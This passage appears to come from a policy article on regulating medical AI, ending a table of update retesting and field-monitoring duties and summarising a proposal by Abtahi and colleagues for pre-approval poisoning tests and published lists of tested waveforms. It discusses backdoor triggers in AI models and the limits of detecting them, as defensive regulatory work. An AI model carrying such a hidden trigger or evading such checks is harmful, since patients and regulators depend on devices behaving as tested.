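| Retesting after updates | quality rules require tests of changes | MDR requires tests of changes | repeating the trigger probes |
| Field monitoring | law requires reports of serious malfunctions and a plan for security flaws | MDR requires surveillance and reports of serious incidents | running a second model |

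Abtahi and colleagues propose that regulators require poisoning tests before approval and create a system for reporting suspected attacks. A general requirement to "test for backdoors" would be hard to enforce, because no test can rule out every trigger. Regulators could instead require manufacturers to publish which waveforms they tested, at what strength and through which hardware. They could then compare products and add waveforms as researchers discover new attacks.
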